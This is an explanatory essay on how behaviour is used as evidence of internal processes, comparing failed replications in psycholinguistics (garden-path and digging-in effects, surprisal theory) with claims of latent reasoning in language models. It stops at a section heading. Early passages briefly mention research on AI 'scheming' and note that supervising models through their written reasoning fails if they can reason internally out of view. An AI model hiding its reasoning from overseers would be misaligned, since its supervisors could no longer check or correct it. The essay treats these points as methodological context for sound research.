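# Telling a fragile effect from a real one: what failed replications in psycholinguistics teach about claims of internal computation in AI models

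## How behaviour is used as evidence of internal computation

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand and produce language. Psycholinguists can't directly observe a reader working out the grammar of a sentence, so they measure behaviour, such as the time the reader spends on each word, and infer the mental process from it. Researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often reason the same way. They ask a model a question and use its answer to infer something about the computation that produced it. A behavioural signature is a pattern in behaviour that researchers take to reveal a particular internal process.

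Behavioural signatures have a mixed record. Several well-known ones in psycholinguistics disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language caused great excitement but failed because of researcher bias, weak scientific practice and unclear ideas about what would count as evidence. The paper recommends that researchers who look for "scheming" in AI systems (the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend) rely less on anecdotes and use proper control conditions.

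The question also matters in practice, because developers hope to supervise AI systems by reading the reasoning that the systems write out before they answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that the reliability of such supervision depends on whether models need to write out their reasoning or can do the same work internally.

### From a pattern to a process

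An experimenter reasons that if process M is at work, pattern B should appear, and then looks for B. Finding B makes M more credible, but only to the extent that B would have been unlikely without M.

People often drop that last condition. Without it, the argument is a logical error called affirming the consequent: if M then B; B; therefore M. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find this error in neuroscience, where a network may be taken to work as the brain does because its activity correlates with brain data. They illustrate the error with two mantelpiece clocks that have the same face, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but the mechanism of one reveals nothing about the mechanism of the other.

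Probability theory puts a size on the inference. Bayes' theorem, which *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies to the step from brain activity to mental process, reads in the present notation:

P(M | B) = P(B | M) × P(M) / P(B)

The left side is the probability of the process given the pattern. The denominator, P(B), counts every way the pattern can arise, including ways that have nothing to do with M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher initially gives M a 50% probability, and that M would produce the pattern 90% of the time. How much the pattern should raise that probability then depends on how often it would appear without M. If it would appear 80% of the time without M, seeing it raises the probability of M to only 53%. If it would appear 10% of the time, seeing it raises the probability to 90%.

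It therefore helps to choose, before collecting any data, conditions in which rival theories predict different results. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, calls this forward inference and gives an example from memory research. People sometimes remember seeing a word in a list, and sometimes just know that it was there. One theory holds that the two experiences differ only in the strength of a single memory signal, and another that they draw on two distinct processes. Brain scans showed one region more active for "remember" judgments and a different region more active for "know" judgments, which favoured two processes. Henson and colleagues then noticed a third possibility, that the second region was active when people were unsure and checking their answer. A follow-up experiment that asked for confidence ratings supported this explanation, which overturned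 the original interpretation even though the first result had been a sound comparison of the two theories.

### Measuring how people read

A garden-path sentence leads readers into a wrong analysis that a later word forces them to revise. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most readers first take the girl to be feeding the lamb, but "was" shows that somebody fed the lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time that readers need at "was" and just after it, compared with the unambiguous version. Many psycholinguists treat it as a signature of reanalysis, in which the reader goes back and rebuilds the structure of the sentence.

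Self-paced reading is the simplest way to measure the effect. A participant presses a key to reveal each word while dashes hide the others, and the time between two presses counts as the reading time of the word. The method is cheap, but difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next one or two instead, because people press the key before they have finished processing the word. Some press without reading at all, so experimenters add comprehension questions.

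The Maze task deals with both problems. At each position in a sentence, the participant sees two words and has to pick the only one that can continue the sentence (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026, *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*). This forces the participant to process each word before moving on, so the delay tends to fall on the word that caused it. The drawback is that participants read less naturally.

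The N400 is a brain response that can be measured without a key press. Electrodes on the scalp record small changes in voltage, and about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage becomes more negative (hence the N). This change is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before or was hard to predict from it. The brain's other activity hides the response to a single word, so researchers average over many words and people.

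### Language models and surprisal

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words, such as "gine" in "Imagine". They enter the network as lists of numbers and pass through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers. The numbers computed inside the network are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts them into probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

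These probabilities give a measure of how unexpected a word is. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. In the form used by Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, with logarithms to base 2 and the result in bits:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Futrell and colleagues tested networks with experiments designed for people, treating surprisal as the model's counterpart of reading time. A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and a word with probability 1/128 has a surprisal of 7 bits.

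Surprisal theory links the two measures. It proposes that the time a word takes to read increases in proportion to its surprisal. This offers a serious alternative to the reanalysis account of garden paths, because readers may slow down at "was" simply because the word is improbable, without reanalysing the sentence.

### Reanalysis or surprise?

Both accounts predict a slowdown, but its size might distinguish them. Timkey and colleagues calculate how much of the slowdown surprisal explains, using data from a large self-paced reading experiment that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. Readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the two words after it in the ambiguous version than in the unambiguous one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned those words about 4 bits more surprisal in the ambiguous version. Elsewhere in the experiment, each extra bit was associated with about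 2 extra milliseconds of reading time. Surprisal therefore accounts for only about 8 milliseconds of the slowdown, which was nearly 40 times as large.

Surprisal could still explain the human effect if GPT-2 underpredicts it only because the model keeps more readings of a sentence available than a person can. The model would then assign lower surprisal when an unlikely reading turned out to be right. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses, limiting them to between 1 and 1,000 analyses at a time. Fewer analyses did produce larger predicted effects, but the predictions stayed far below the human effect even when the researchers removed every correct analysis. This rules out one alternative to reanalysis and so makes reanalysis more plausible, though the study did not observe it directly.

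Another defence has had more success. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) trained existing models further on garden-path sentences so that their surprisal would match human reading times. The adjusted models captured the slowdown on sentences held back from that training. Models adjusted on one type of garden path also captured the slowdown in other types, but not the kinds of difficulty that psycholinguists usually attribute to limits of memory.

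How much should this count for surprisal? Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, gives a reason for caution that takes two lines of algebra. Let d(w | c) be the difficulty of word w in context c, with any values at all, subject to mild technical conditions. Now define a language model by

q(w | c) = exp(−d(w | c)) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is the sum of exp(−d) over all possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives −log q(w | c) = d(w | c) + log Z(c). The last term depends only on the context, and the theory already allows a baseline that varies with context. So for every pattern of reading difficulty, including patterns that no human has ever shown, some language model exists whose surprisal fits it perfectly. In terms of Bayes' theorem, an account that could have accommodated any result gains nothing from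 the actual one.

Cotterell proposes choosing the language model on grounds other than reading times. Psycholinguists once did roughly this by using models trained only to predict ordinary text, which gave them a testable prediction that better models of text would predict reading times better. In the studies Cotterell reviews, the fit to reading times improved as models grew, up to a point, and then got worse. By the same standard, the adjusted models' success on types of garden-path sentence outside their extra training is stronger evidence than their success on the type they were trained on. It shows that surprisal can produce the human pattern, though whether it does so in human readers remains open.

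### A right answer without written steps

The AI example involves the same kind of inference. Suppose we ask a model "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", do not let it write anything before the answer, and it replies "Yoko Ono". This suggests, but does not establish, that the network first found John Lennon and then his spouse, all in its activations. That would be latent reasoning, which means combining steps inside the network without writing them out. Because the layers run in a fixed order, the network would have to identify Lennon in an earlier layer than the one where it retrieves his spouse.

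A model could also reach the right answer by a shortcut, which skips the computation the test was meant to detect. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, and a network trained on them may have memorised the pairing. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-step questions correctly without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. How strongly that score supports a claim of latent reasoning depends on how well the questions block shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, because a model that can combine facts in other settings may fail when the experiment is artificial.

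Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, relate both mistakes to the distinction in linguistics between performance (what a system does on a test) and competence (the underlying ability). In one of their examples, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Its scores fell sharply when another researcher made small changes to the test stories.

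*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), which discusses using chatbots to model mental disorders, distinguishes rival accounts from alternative explanations. A rival account proposes a different version of the human process under study. An alternative explanation attributes the result entirely to the input, the training or the measurement, with no such process involved. Alternative explanations do more damage to a claim than rival accounts like those in the garden-path debate. For language models, the most pressing alternative explanation is that the training text already contained the test and descriptions of how people answer it. Psycholinguists seldom have this problem with human participants. However, researchers with access to a network can record and overwrite its activations, which nobody can do to a human reader.

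### Interactions

Many claims about mental processes concern a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. One example is the claimed "digging-in effect", in which a wrong interpretation of a sentence becomes harder to abandon the longer a reader has held it. Testing this claim takes four kinds of sentence. The reading times below, for the word that resolves the ambiguity, are invented.

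| | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | Garden-path effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 400 ms | 450 ms | 50 ms |
| Long sentence | 420 ms | 510 ms | 90 ms |

The interaction is 90 − 50 = 40 milliseconds. The two ambiguous sentences differ by 60 milliseconds, but 20 of those are not due to ambiguity, because the long sentence is slower even when it is clear.

Subtraction of this kind can also sharpen a claim about a network. Futrell and colleagues gave four networks sentences that began like "When the dog scratched the vet", with or without a comma after the verb. Leaving out the comma raised surprisal later in the sentence for all four, but that alone might reflect a general response to missing commas. The researchers therefore added a version with "struggled", which cannot take "the vet" as its object, so the missing comma should not mislead anyone who knows the verb's grammar. Only the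 two networks trained on large amounts of text showed a reliably smaller effect with such verbs. A general response to missing commas would have been the same for both kinds of verb, so the interaction is much better evidence that these two networks use the verb's grammar.

An interaction can still mislead, because a general slowdown can produce one. If tired readers are 20% slower at everything, reading times of 400 and 450 milliseconds become 480 and 540, and the difference grows from 50 to 60 even though nobody handles ambiguity differently. Henson raises the same problem for brain scans and notes that it doesn't affect a crossover, where the difference changes direction between conditions.

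### Repeating a study and diagnosing a failure

Researchers use "replication" for several activities. One is rerunning the original code on the original data, which can expose a programming error but cannot show whether new readers would behave as the original ones did. A direct replication collects new data and keeps the design and analysis as close to the original as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different method or different materials, for instance the Maze task instead of self-paced reading.

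Direct replications are scarce. In *Assessing the replication landscape in experimental linguistics*, Kobrock and Roettger (2023) classed a replication as direct if it made no changes to the original design, partial if it made one, and conceptual if it made two or more. Of 151 self-described replications, 11 were direct, and only five of those were by independent teams. Kobrock and Roettger estimate that one experimental article in 1,250 contains an independent direct replication. The shortage matters because a failed conceptual replication settles little, since defenders of the original claim can always blame the changes. Successful conceptual replications don't guarantee much either. Kobrock and Roettger point to effects that had support from dozens or even hundreds of conceptual replications but did not hold up when researchers repeated the original studies directly.

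An effect may fail to replicate for three broad reasons. First, chance or the researchers' analysis choices may have produced it. The natural test is a larger direct replication with the analysis fixed in advance. Second, the effect may be real but caused by a confound that varied with the supposed cause, as the number of web pages about Lennon and Ono varies with a model's chance to reason about them. More data of the same kind will not help, because the confound will keep reproducing the effect. The researcher needs a design that separates the two causes. Third, the effect may be real but appear only under certain conditions, such as in models above a certain size.

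The easiest explanation for a failed replication is that the effect occurs only under certain conditions, since every replication differs from the original in some way, such as the participants, the sentences or the version of the model. But a boundary condition proposed only after a failure is a new hypothesis. Researchers need to test it in a separate experiment by deliberately varying the condition and checking whether the effect appears only when the condition is met.

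## A failed replication in detail: the digging-in effect in sentence reading

According to the digging-in hypothesis, a wrong analysis of a sentence becomes harder to undo the longer a reader holds it. In "As the author wrote the book grew," most readers first take "the book" to be what the author wrote, then have to reinterpret it as the subject of a new clause when they reach "grew." In "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew," they hold the wrong reading for two more words. If the hypothesis is right, the ambiguity should slow readers more at "grew" in the longer sentence.

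Some of the best evidence comes from judgments that people make after reading. Tabor and Hutchins, in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, describe a 1991 experiment in which Ferreira and Henderson showed people sentences rapidly, one word at a time, and asked whether each sentence was grammatical. People accepted "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time, but only 18% of the time when "that the city bordered" followed "the town". Longer sentences are harder anyway, so Ferreira and Henderson also used versions without the garden path, such as "After the Martians invaded the town the people were evacuated." In those, the extra words lowered acceptance from 82% to 64%. The extra words therefore lowered acceptance by 51 percentage points with the garden path and 18 without it, an interaction of 33 points.

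A judgment at the end of a sentence can't show when the difficulty arose. Readers might get past "was" equally fast in both versions and struggle only when they have to decide. To show that commitment builds up during reading, researchers needed reading times, and by 2004 the evidence from these was mixed. Frazier and Rayner had found slower reading after long ambiguous stretches in 1982, but their sentences also differed in other ways. Ferreira and Henderson found in 1993 that readers spent longer on the disambiguating word after short ambiguous stretches, although their comparison with control sentences showed a non-significant trend towards digging-in.

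### Why some theories predict digging-in

Tabor and Hutchins had a computer model of reading, SOPARSE, in which the effect follows from the basic mechanism. Each word activates a small fragment of sentence structure with places where other fragments can attach. "Wrote", for example, has a place for the thing written. Fragments form links that vary continuously in strength, and incompatible links compete. A link grows faster the stronger it already is, the more active its two fragments are, and the better they fit together. The model's reading time for a word is how long the structure takes to settle.

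In the example, a link between "wrote" and "the book" forms at once and keeps strengthening while the reader takes in "describing Babylon". When "grew" arrives, the correct link starts weak and has to overcome one that has had longer to strengthen. The model needs this self-reinforcement so that good analyses win out over poor ones. Tabor and Hutchins did not add it to explain garden paths.

Surprisal theory, in its standard form, has no such mechanism. It assumes that the reader keeps every possible analysis in play, weighted by its probability. The probability of the next word w in context C is then a weighted sum over the analyses T:

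P(w | C) = Σ P(w | T, C) × P(T | C)

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, give an example with two analyses. The wrong one has a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. The critical word has a probability of 0.004 under the wrong analysis and 0.5 under the right one. Its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1032, so its surprisal is 3.3 bits. Words inserted before it change its surprisal only if they change one of these probabilities. If "describing Babylon" fits both analyses equally well and doesn't help the reader predict what comes next, surprisal at "grew" stays at 3.3 bits however long the reader has waited.

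So the two theories disagree about a measurable quantity, and a reliable interaction at "grew" would count against the standard form of surprisal theory.

### The 2004 experiment

Tabor and Hutchins tested for the interaction in Experiment 2, a self-paced reading study with 48 students and 36 items. Each item had a short and a long ambiguous version, and two controls in which "wrote" already had an object, as in "As the author wrote the essay the book (describing Babylon) grew." The model predicted that the extra words would slow reading of "grew" more in the ambiguous versions than in the controls.

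The researchers tested the interaction twice with the F statistic, which compares the variation due to an effect with the variation expected by chance. Averaging over sentences to get one set of figures per reader gave F1(1,47) = 9.20, p < .01. Averaging over readers to get one set per sentence gave F2(1,35) = 4.61, p < .04. This second, by-items test is used to judge whether the result would hold for other sentences of the same type. The result was only narrowly significant, since the 5% threshold for F2 here is about 4.1.

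SOPARSE predicts a small garden-path effect in the short sentences too, but readers were not significantly slower at "grew" in the ambiguous version than in the control. Tabor and Hutchins suggested that the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the effect.

They also reran the analysis in four ways:

- without trials on which the reader had answered the comprehension question wrongly;
- without seven items whose opening word did not refer to time, as "as" does;
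- with only the 29 items in which readers usually took the modifier to describe the noun before it;
- without six items in which a phrase like "book describing" could pass for a compound noun, like "mountain climbing".

Each time, the by-items interaction went from significant to marginal. This is weaker evidence of fragility than it may seem, because dropping a fifth of the items makes any real effect harder to detect, and the average reading times stayed similar in the three item checks. Excluding trials with wrong answers also removed more of the long ambiguous sentences, where digging-in should be strongest, because readers answered 83% of questions correctly after those sentences and 88% or 89% after the others. Still, a result this close to the significance threshold needed a larger replication.

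Tabor and Hutchins also put the critical word last in every sentence, a choice that turned out to matter more. They hoped a one-word ending would concentrate the difficulty in one place, since earlier researchers had struggled to find length effects in reading times. They knew that reading times on last words are noisy, but an anonymous reviewer raised a different problem. Readers may do extra processing at the end of a sentence, known as wrap-up, so a delay there need not come from ordinary word-by-word reading.

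Tabor and Hutchins conceded that their experiment could not rule this out. They accepted that readers might well pause to take stock of a sentence, but replied that nobody had explained why the pause should be longer in some conditions than in others. If people needed more rest after a long garden path because recovery was harder, the pause would still reflect how they had parsed the sentence.

### Two experiments with more readers

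In their second paper from 2026, Maina-Kilaas and Levy tried twice to find the effect. They used sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", with or without "for hiring" after "policy". Some sentences ended at the critical word "changed" and others continued, for instance with "for a second time". The controls removed the ambiguity by adding a comma after "adapt" or giving the verb its own object ("adapt their strategies").

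The first experiment used the Maze task. The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 167 who chose the right word from each pair at least 80% of the time in unrelated filler sentences. Of the 30 items, 22 continued after the critical word and eight ended there. For the second experiment, the researchers returned to self-paced reading and kept 225 of 233 readers. Each of its 36 items had versions that ended at the critical word and versions that continued.

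Their results need some decoding before anyone can compare them with ordinary reading times. The statistical model codes ambiguous sentences as +1 and unambiguous ones as −1, and long sentences as +1 and short ones as −1. With A for ambiguity and L for length, the average reading time is

time = b₀ + b₁A + b₂L + b₃AL

A changes by two between unambiguous and ambiguous sentences, so the average garden-path effect is 2b₁. The effect is 2b₁ + 2b₃ in long sentences and 2b₁ − 2b₃ in short ones. The digging-in effect is the difference between these, 4b₃, in milliseconds. Mistaking the published interaction coefficient, b₃, for the effect itself understates the effect by a factor of four.

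Both tasks showed clear garden-path effects. The coefficient for ambiguity was 225.79 ms in the Maze, which means a garden-path effect of about 452 ms, twice the coefficient. In self-paced reading, the coefficient was 34.45 ms in the middle of a sentence and 75.87 ms at the end, which means effects of about 69 and 152 ms. The table shows the results for digging-in. The probability of direction is the probability, given the data and the statistical model, that the effect has the same sign as the estimate. Maina-Kilaas and Levy count an effect as significant when this probability is above 97.5%, which corresponds roughly to p < .05.

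| Task and position of critical word | Interaction coefficient | Probability of direction | Digging-in effect (4 × coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, all items | 11.71 ms | 70.83% | 47 ms |
| Maze, end of sentence | 93.64 ms | 97.38% | 375 ms |
| Maze, earlier | −18.24 ms | 76.30% | −73 ms |
| Self-paced, all conditions | 5.66 ms | 76.63% | 23 ms |
| Self-paced, end of sentence | 19.69 ms | 92.62% | 79 ms |
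| Self-paced, earlier | −8.68 ms | 82.91% | −35 ms |

Neither overall interaction comes near the threshold, but the overall figures mix two patterns. At the end of a sentence, the estimates point towards digging-in in both tasks, and elsewhere they point the other way. The Maze average therefore depends heavily on how many items of each kind the researchers wrote. Weighting the two estimates by their item counts, eight and 22, gives 11.6 ms, almost exactly the published overall figure. An experiment with only sentence-final items, like the one in 2004, would have sampled only the pattern that points towards digging-in.

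### Was the sentence ending to blame?

Tabor and Hutchins had to decide where their sentences would end before anybody read them, so they can't have chosen the last word after seeing that experiment's reading times. They also explained their reason and discussed the risk. The main problem here therefore doesn't fit a common suspicion about failed replications, that the original researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. If the position of the critical word produced the effect, the flaw is in the design, and testing more readers would not have exposed it.

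There is some evidence that wrap-up at the end of a sentence causes the digging-in effect, but it does not establish the cause. If wrap-up is responsible, the ambiguity-by-length interaction should differ between the end of a sentence and the middle, which makes it a three-way interaction. Maina-Kilaas and Levy tested this in the self-paced experiment, where every item appeared in both positions. The coefficient was 14.42 ms and the probability of direction was 96.63%, short of their 97.5% threshold. None of the four separate trends in the table passed it either. The two experiments agree on the direction, which strengthens the case, but the large Maze estimate rests on only eight sentence-final items.

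Maina-Kilaas and Levy also mention no preregistration, although they have published their data and analysis scripts. In the Maze experiment, sentence position varied unsystematically from item to item, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers planned to split the results by position. The second experiment is more convincing on this point because they built the comparison into the materials.

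They emphasize two other self-paced reading results that did pass the threshold. The garden-path effect was larger at the end of a sentence (coefficient 19.65 ms, probability of direction 98.43%), and so was the slowdown in long sentences (36.43 ms, 100%). They take these as a sign that ambiguity and length each interact with sentence endings, but not with each other. However, those two interactions alone cannot explain the 2004 finding. Suppose a sentence ending adds 80 ms to the delay from ambiguity and 150 ms to the delay from length. A long ambiguous sentence then gets both additions, but the garden-path effect grows by the same 80 ms in short and long sentences, so length still makes no difference to it. To produce a pattern like digging-in, the two delays have to combine into more than their sum. This could happen if wrap-up lengthened all the delays in proportion, as in the earlier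 example of tired readers.

Research on wrap-up gives the suspicion some further support. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens*, analysed reading times from several collections of English text. They first predicted the reading time for each word from its surprisal, frequency and length, and from the same properties of the words just before it. Then they added the surprisal of everything earlier in the sentence. This often improved predictions for words at the end of a clause or sentence but did little for words in the middle. Words at the end tended to take longer to read when the earlier material was more surprising.

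That partly answers Tabor and Hutchins's question of why wrap-up should take longer in some conditions. Wrap-up does not seem to be a fixed pause that cancels out when researchers subtract one condition from another. But the finding is a correlation, and it varied between the collections and was weaker in self-paced reading than in eye tracking. It shows that wrap-up depends on the preceding text, but not whether ambiguity and length combine in the way the 2004 result requires.

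Stowe, Kaan and colleagues (2018), in *The Sentence Wrap-up Dogma*, think psycholinguists worry too much about sentence endings. They complain that "wrap-up" has no clear definition and that people use it for both the slowdown and the process that supposedly causes it. They reviewed studies of electrical brain responses and found little evidence that the end of a sentence distorts the effects of earlier manipulations. Their argument applies only partly to the digging-in experiments, because they accept that reading times rise at sentence endings. They see a clearer danger in asking people to judge each sentence, because readers then have to decide at the last word. Tabor and Hutchins avoided this in Experiment 2 by asking comprehension questions instead.

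A more direct test would take the 2004 sentences, add versions that continue after "grew", and change nothing else. The 2026 experiments used new sentences, readers recruited online and a different statistical method. Their self-paced analysis also kept only trials with correct answers, whereas Tabor and Hutchins had kept all trials. By Kobrock and Roettger's standard, both experiments count as conceptual replications. The conditions closest to the original, self-paced reading with the critical word at the end, produced an estimate in the same direction as the original effect.

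### How large an effect could the new experiments have missed?

A probability of direction of 70% or 80% means that the data leave the sign of an effect uncertain, not that the effect is zero. Maina-Kilaas and Levy describe their results as statistically inconclusive on whether people show a reverse effect.

If the uncertainty around each coefficient follows a bell curve, their self-paced result for words in the middle of a sentence is compatible with a digging-in effect anywhere from roughly −106 to +37 ms. The equivalent range in the Maze is about −273 to +127 ms. In self-paced reading, commitment to a wrong analysis could therefore still add as much as 37 ms to a garden-path effect that averages 69 ms. The experiments make a very large real-time effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

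The extra words in the long sentences may make the critical word slightly more predictable, which could hide a real build-up of commitment. To check for this in the same data, Maina-Kilaas and Levy used surprisal from 16 language models to predict how long people should take on each word, and compared the predictions with actual reading times. In the Maze, leaving out sentence-final items, people took 522 ms longer than predicted at the critical word in short ambiguous sentences and 513 ms longer in long ones. In self-paced reading, the figures were 63 and 59 ms. Surprisal badly underestimates the garden-path slowdown at both lengths, but the underestimate does not grow with length, as it should if readers were digging in. Maina-Kilaas and Levy did not report how precise these differences are, so they add some support to the null result but do not resolve the uncertainty left by the ranges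 above.

### Other evidence for digging-in

If commitment strengthens with time, it should strengthen correct analyses too. Paape and Vasishth (2016) tested this in *Local Coherence and Preemptive Digging-in Effects in German*, using sentences that contain a misleading stretch of words. The verb comes last in German subordinate clauses, so a clause can have the word order "that one of the generals besieged cities with great determination defended." It means that a general defended besieged cities, but the words "one of the generals besieged cities" also form a plausible sentence, which can distract readers. The control sentences used "some of the generals" instead, and this plural subject blocked the distracting reading because it did not match the singular verb form.

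Paape and Vasishth put extra phrases such as "along the supply lines initially" before the mention of the generals in half of the sentences. These phrases should give readers time to commit to the correct structure, which should weaken the distraction. Forty students read 32 such sentences, and the predicted interaction appeared two words after "besieged" (p = 0.03). That word is well inside the sentence, so this study avoids the weakness of the 2004 experiment.

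It also has weaknesses. The interaction was significant at only one word position, and that was not "besieged", where the distraction should begin. Paape and Vasishth regard it as a delayed response, which is common in self-paced reading, but their report covers seven word positions. If there were no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, seven tests would produce at least one result below .05 about 30% of the time. Neighbouring reading times are related, so the true figure is probably lower. Two and four words further on, people read the distracting sentences faster than the controls, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some readers had given up on the sentence and were just pressing the key. Lower accuracy on the comprehension questions for these sentences (87% against 98%) fits that explanation.

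Paape and Vasishth also discuss Ferreira and Henderson's alternative explanation for the English result. When people read "wrote", its uses with and without an object both become active in memory. Once "the book" appears, the use without an object starts to fade. The longer the ambiguous stretch, the more it fades and the harder it is to recover at "grew". In SOPARSE, the wrong analysis grows stronger instead of the right one fading, but both accounts predict slower reading after a long stretch, so even a perfect replication of the 2004 experiment would not have shown that self-reinforcement was the cause. Paape and Vasishth favour SOPARSE for the German result because fading memory doesn't explain it.

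It also would not have ruled out every version of surprisal theory. In their mathematical paper, Maina-Kilaas and Levy consider readers who can keep only a limited number of analyses in mind. They use a particle filter, a method that represents a probability distribution by a fixed number of guesses, called particles. With ten particles, for example, eight might hold the wrong analysis and two the right one. After each word, the filter weights the particles by how well they predicted it, then uses those weights to draw ten new ones at random from the old, with repeats allowed. By chance, the two correct particles may become three, one or none, and if none remain, the filter has lost the correct analysis.

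The draws favour neither analysis, so the correct one keeps its average share of 20% across many readers, but average surprisal still rises. In the earlier example, a reader who holds both analyses in the right proportions has a surprisal of 3.3 bits at the critical word. After very many draws, each reader has only one analysis left. Surprisal is 8.0 bits for the four readers in five who hold the wrong analysis and 1 bit for the fifth, who holds the right one. The average is 6.6 bits. When the context favours the correct analysis by 80% to 20%, the same process raises the average only from 1.3 to 2.4 bits. The garden-path effect, measured as the gap between the two contexts, therefore grows from 2.0 to 4.2 bits.

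This happens because surprisal is a curved function of probability: going from 0.1 to 0.004 adds far more surprisal than going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes away. Maina-Kilaas and Levy prove that, if the added words carry no information, each round of drawing leaves average surprisal the same or raises it. For N particles, the increase per round is approximately

ΔS ≈ CV² / 2N

where CV measures how much the analysis a reader holds affects the probability of the word, relative to its average probability. The formula is less accurate for very unlikely words. It shows that the effect shrinks as the number of particles grows, and disappears for a reader who can hold every analysis at once.

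Maina-Kilaas and Levy conclude that the absence of real-time digging-in would count against models that redraw their particles after every word. But self-paced reading may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect these models predict. When Maina-Kilaas and Levy converted their language models' surprisal into self-paced reading times, the whole mid-sentence garden-path effect was only about 13 ms. In the particle example, even a very large number of draws only roughly doubles the garden-path effect, which would add another 13 ms or so. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed when the plausible range runs from −106 to +37 ms. Response times in the Maze rise much more with surprisal, but the range there was also wider. The null results are stronger evidence against SOPARSE-style models, which tie reading time directly to the strength of commitment rather than to surprisal, although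 the size of the effect they predict still depends on how the modeller sets the strengths.

The cause of garden-path effects is also still in dispute. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) argue that surprisal from language models is not enough to explain them, while *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* reports models that can.

### The reverse effect in language models

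Language models show a small effect in the opposite direction. Futrell and colleagues adapted 32 sentences from Tabor and Hutchins and measured surprisal at "grew" in four networks. The original comparison was flawed because the long sentences had more words, so the new versions kept the distance from "as" to "grew" the same. The short version put the extra words before the ambiguity, as in "As the author studying Babylon in ancient times wrote the book grew." The long version put them inside it, as in "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew."

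Leaving out the comma after "wrote" raised surprisal at "grew" less in the long version than in the short one. This interaction was significant in two of the networks, one trained on Wikipedia (p < .01) and one trained on much less text (p < .001), but not in the network with the most training data (p = .7) or in one that builds explicit grammatical structures (p = .6).

The later language models that Maina-Kilaas and Levy used, from GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters, showed the same tendency. Treating each model as a participant, the researchers found an interaction of −0.22 bits in mid-sentence and −0.21 bits at the end of a sentence, both above their threshold. The full reduction in the garden-path effect in long sentences was about 0.9 bits. Because the models show the same pattern in both positions, predictability does not explain why people's reading times tend towards digging-in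 only at the end of a sentence.

The reverse effect is less clear as evidence about the networks, because either poor memory or accurate predictions could produce it. Futrell and colleagues designed the test to check whether a network loses track of an unfinished structure as more words go by, and they interpreted a shrinking garden path as a sign that it does. Maina-Kilaas and Levy think the models have learned a fact about language, that the critical word is somewhat more predictable after a long phrase, though they say the reason remains unclear.

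In 2019, Futrell and colleagues described the reverse effect in networks as the opposite of the human pattern, citing Tabor and Hutchins as part of the evidence for what people do. The 2026 estimates for words in mid-sentence point in the same direction for people as for the models, but the human evidence is too weak to establish a reverse effect. The apparent difference between networks and people may have come from measuring people at the end of the sentence.

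## Analysis choices made after seeing the data: the brain response to "a" and "an"

The suspected flaw in the 2004 digging-in experiment was in its design. Other effects come into doubt because of how researchers analyze the data after collecting it. One long dispute of this kind is about whether readers predict the next word, including its sound.

*Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005) reported that readers predict upcoming words. The evidence was the brain's response to "a" and "an", a contrast researchers have since used to test whether language models plan words ahead. By 2018, Google Scholar listed 766 citations of the study.

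### Why test the article?

The N400 brain response is smaller for words that people expect. Researchers usually measure expectation by cloze probability, the percentage of people who continue a sentence fragment with a given word. DeLong and colleagues gave people the fragment "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", and 86% continued with "a". When the fragment ended with "a", 89% continued with "kite".

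A smaller N400 at "kite" than at "airplane" could mean that readers predicted "kite", or only that "kite" is easier to fit into a sentence about a breezy day once it has arrived. The articles avoid this problem because "a" and "an" mean the same thing. If the brain responds more strongly to "an" in this sentence, before any noun appears, the reader probably already expected a word that begins with a consonant.

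"An" is also longer and rarer than "a", which could make it harder to process in any sentence. DeLong and colleagues therefore used each article-noun pair as the expected continuation in one sentence and the unexpected continuation in another, so that differences between the words would cancel out. They also predicted that the N400 at the article would shrink steadily as the article's cloze probability rose. This would suggest that readers hold several possible continuations in mind, each with its own strength.

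### From 2,560 responses to ten averages

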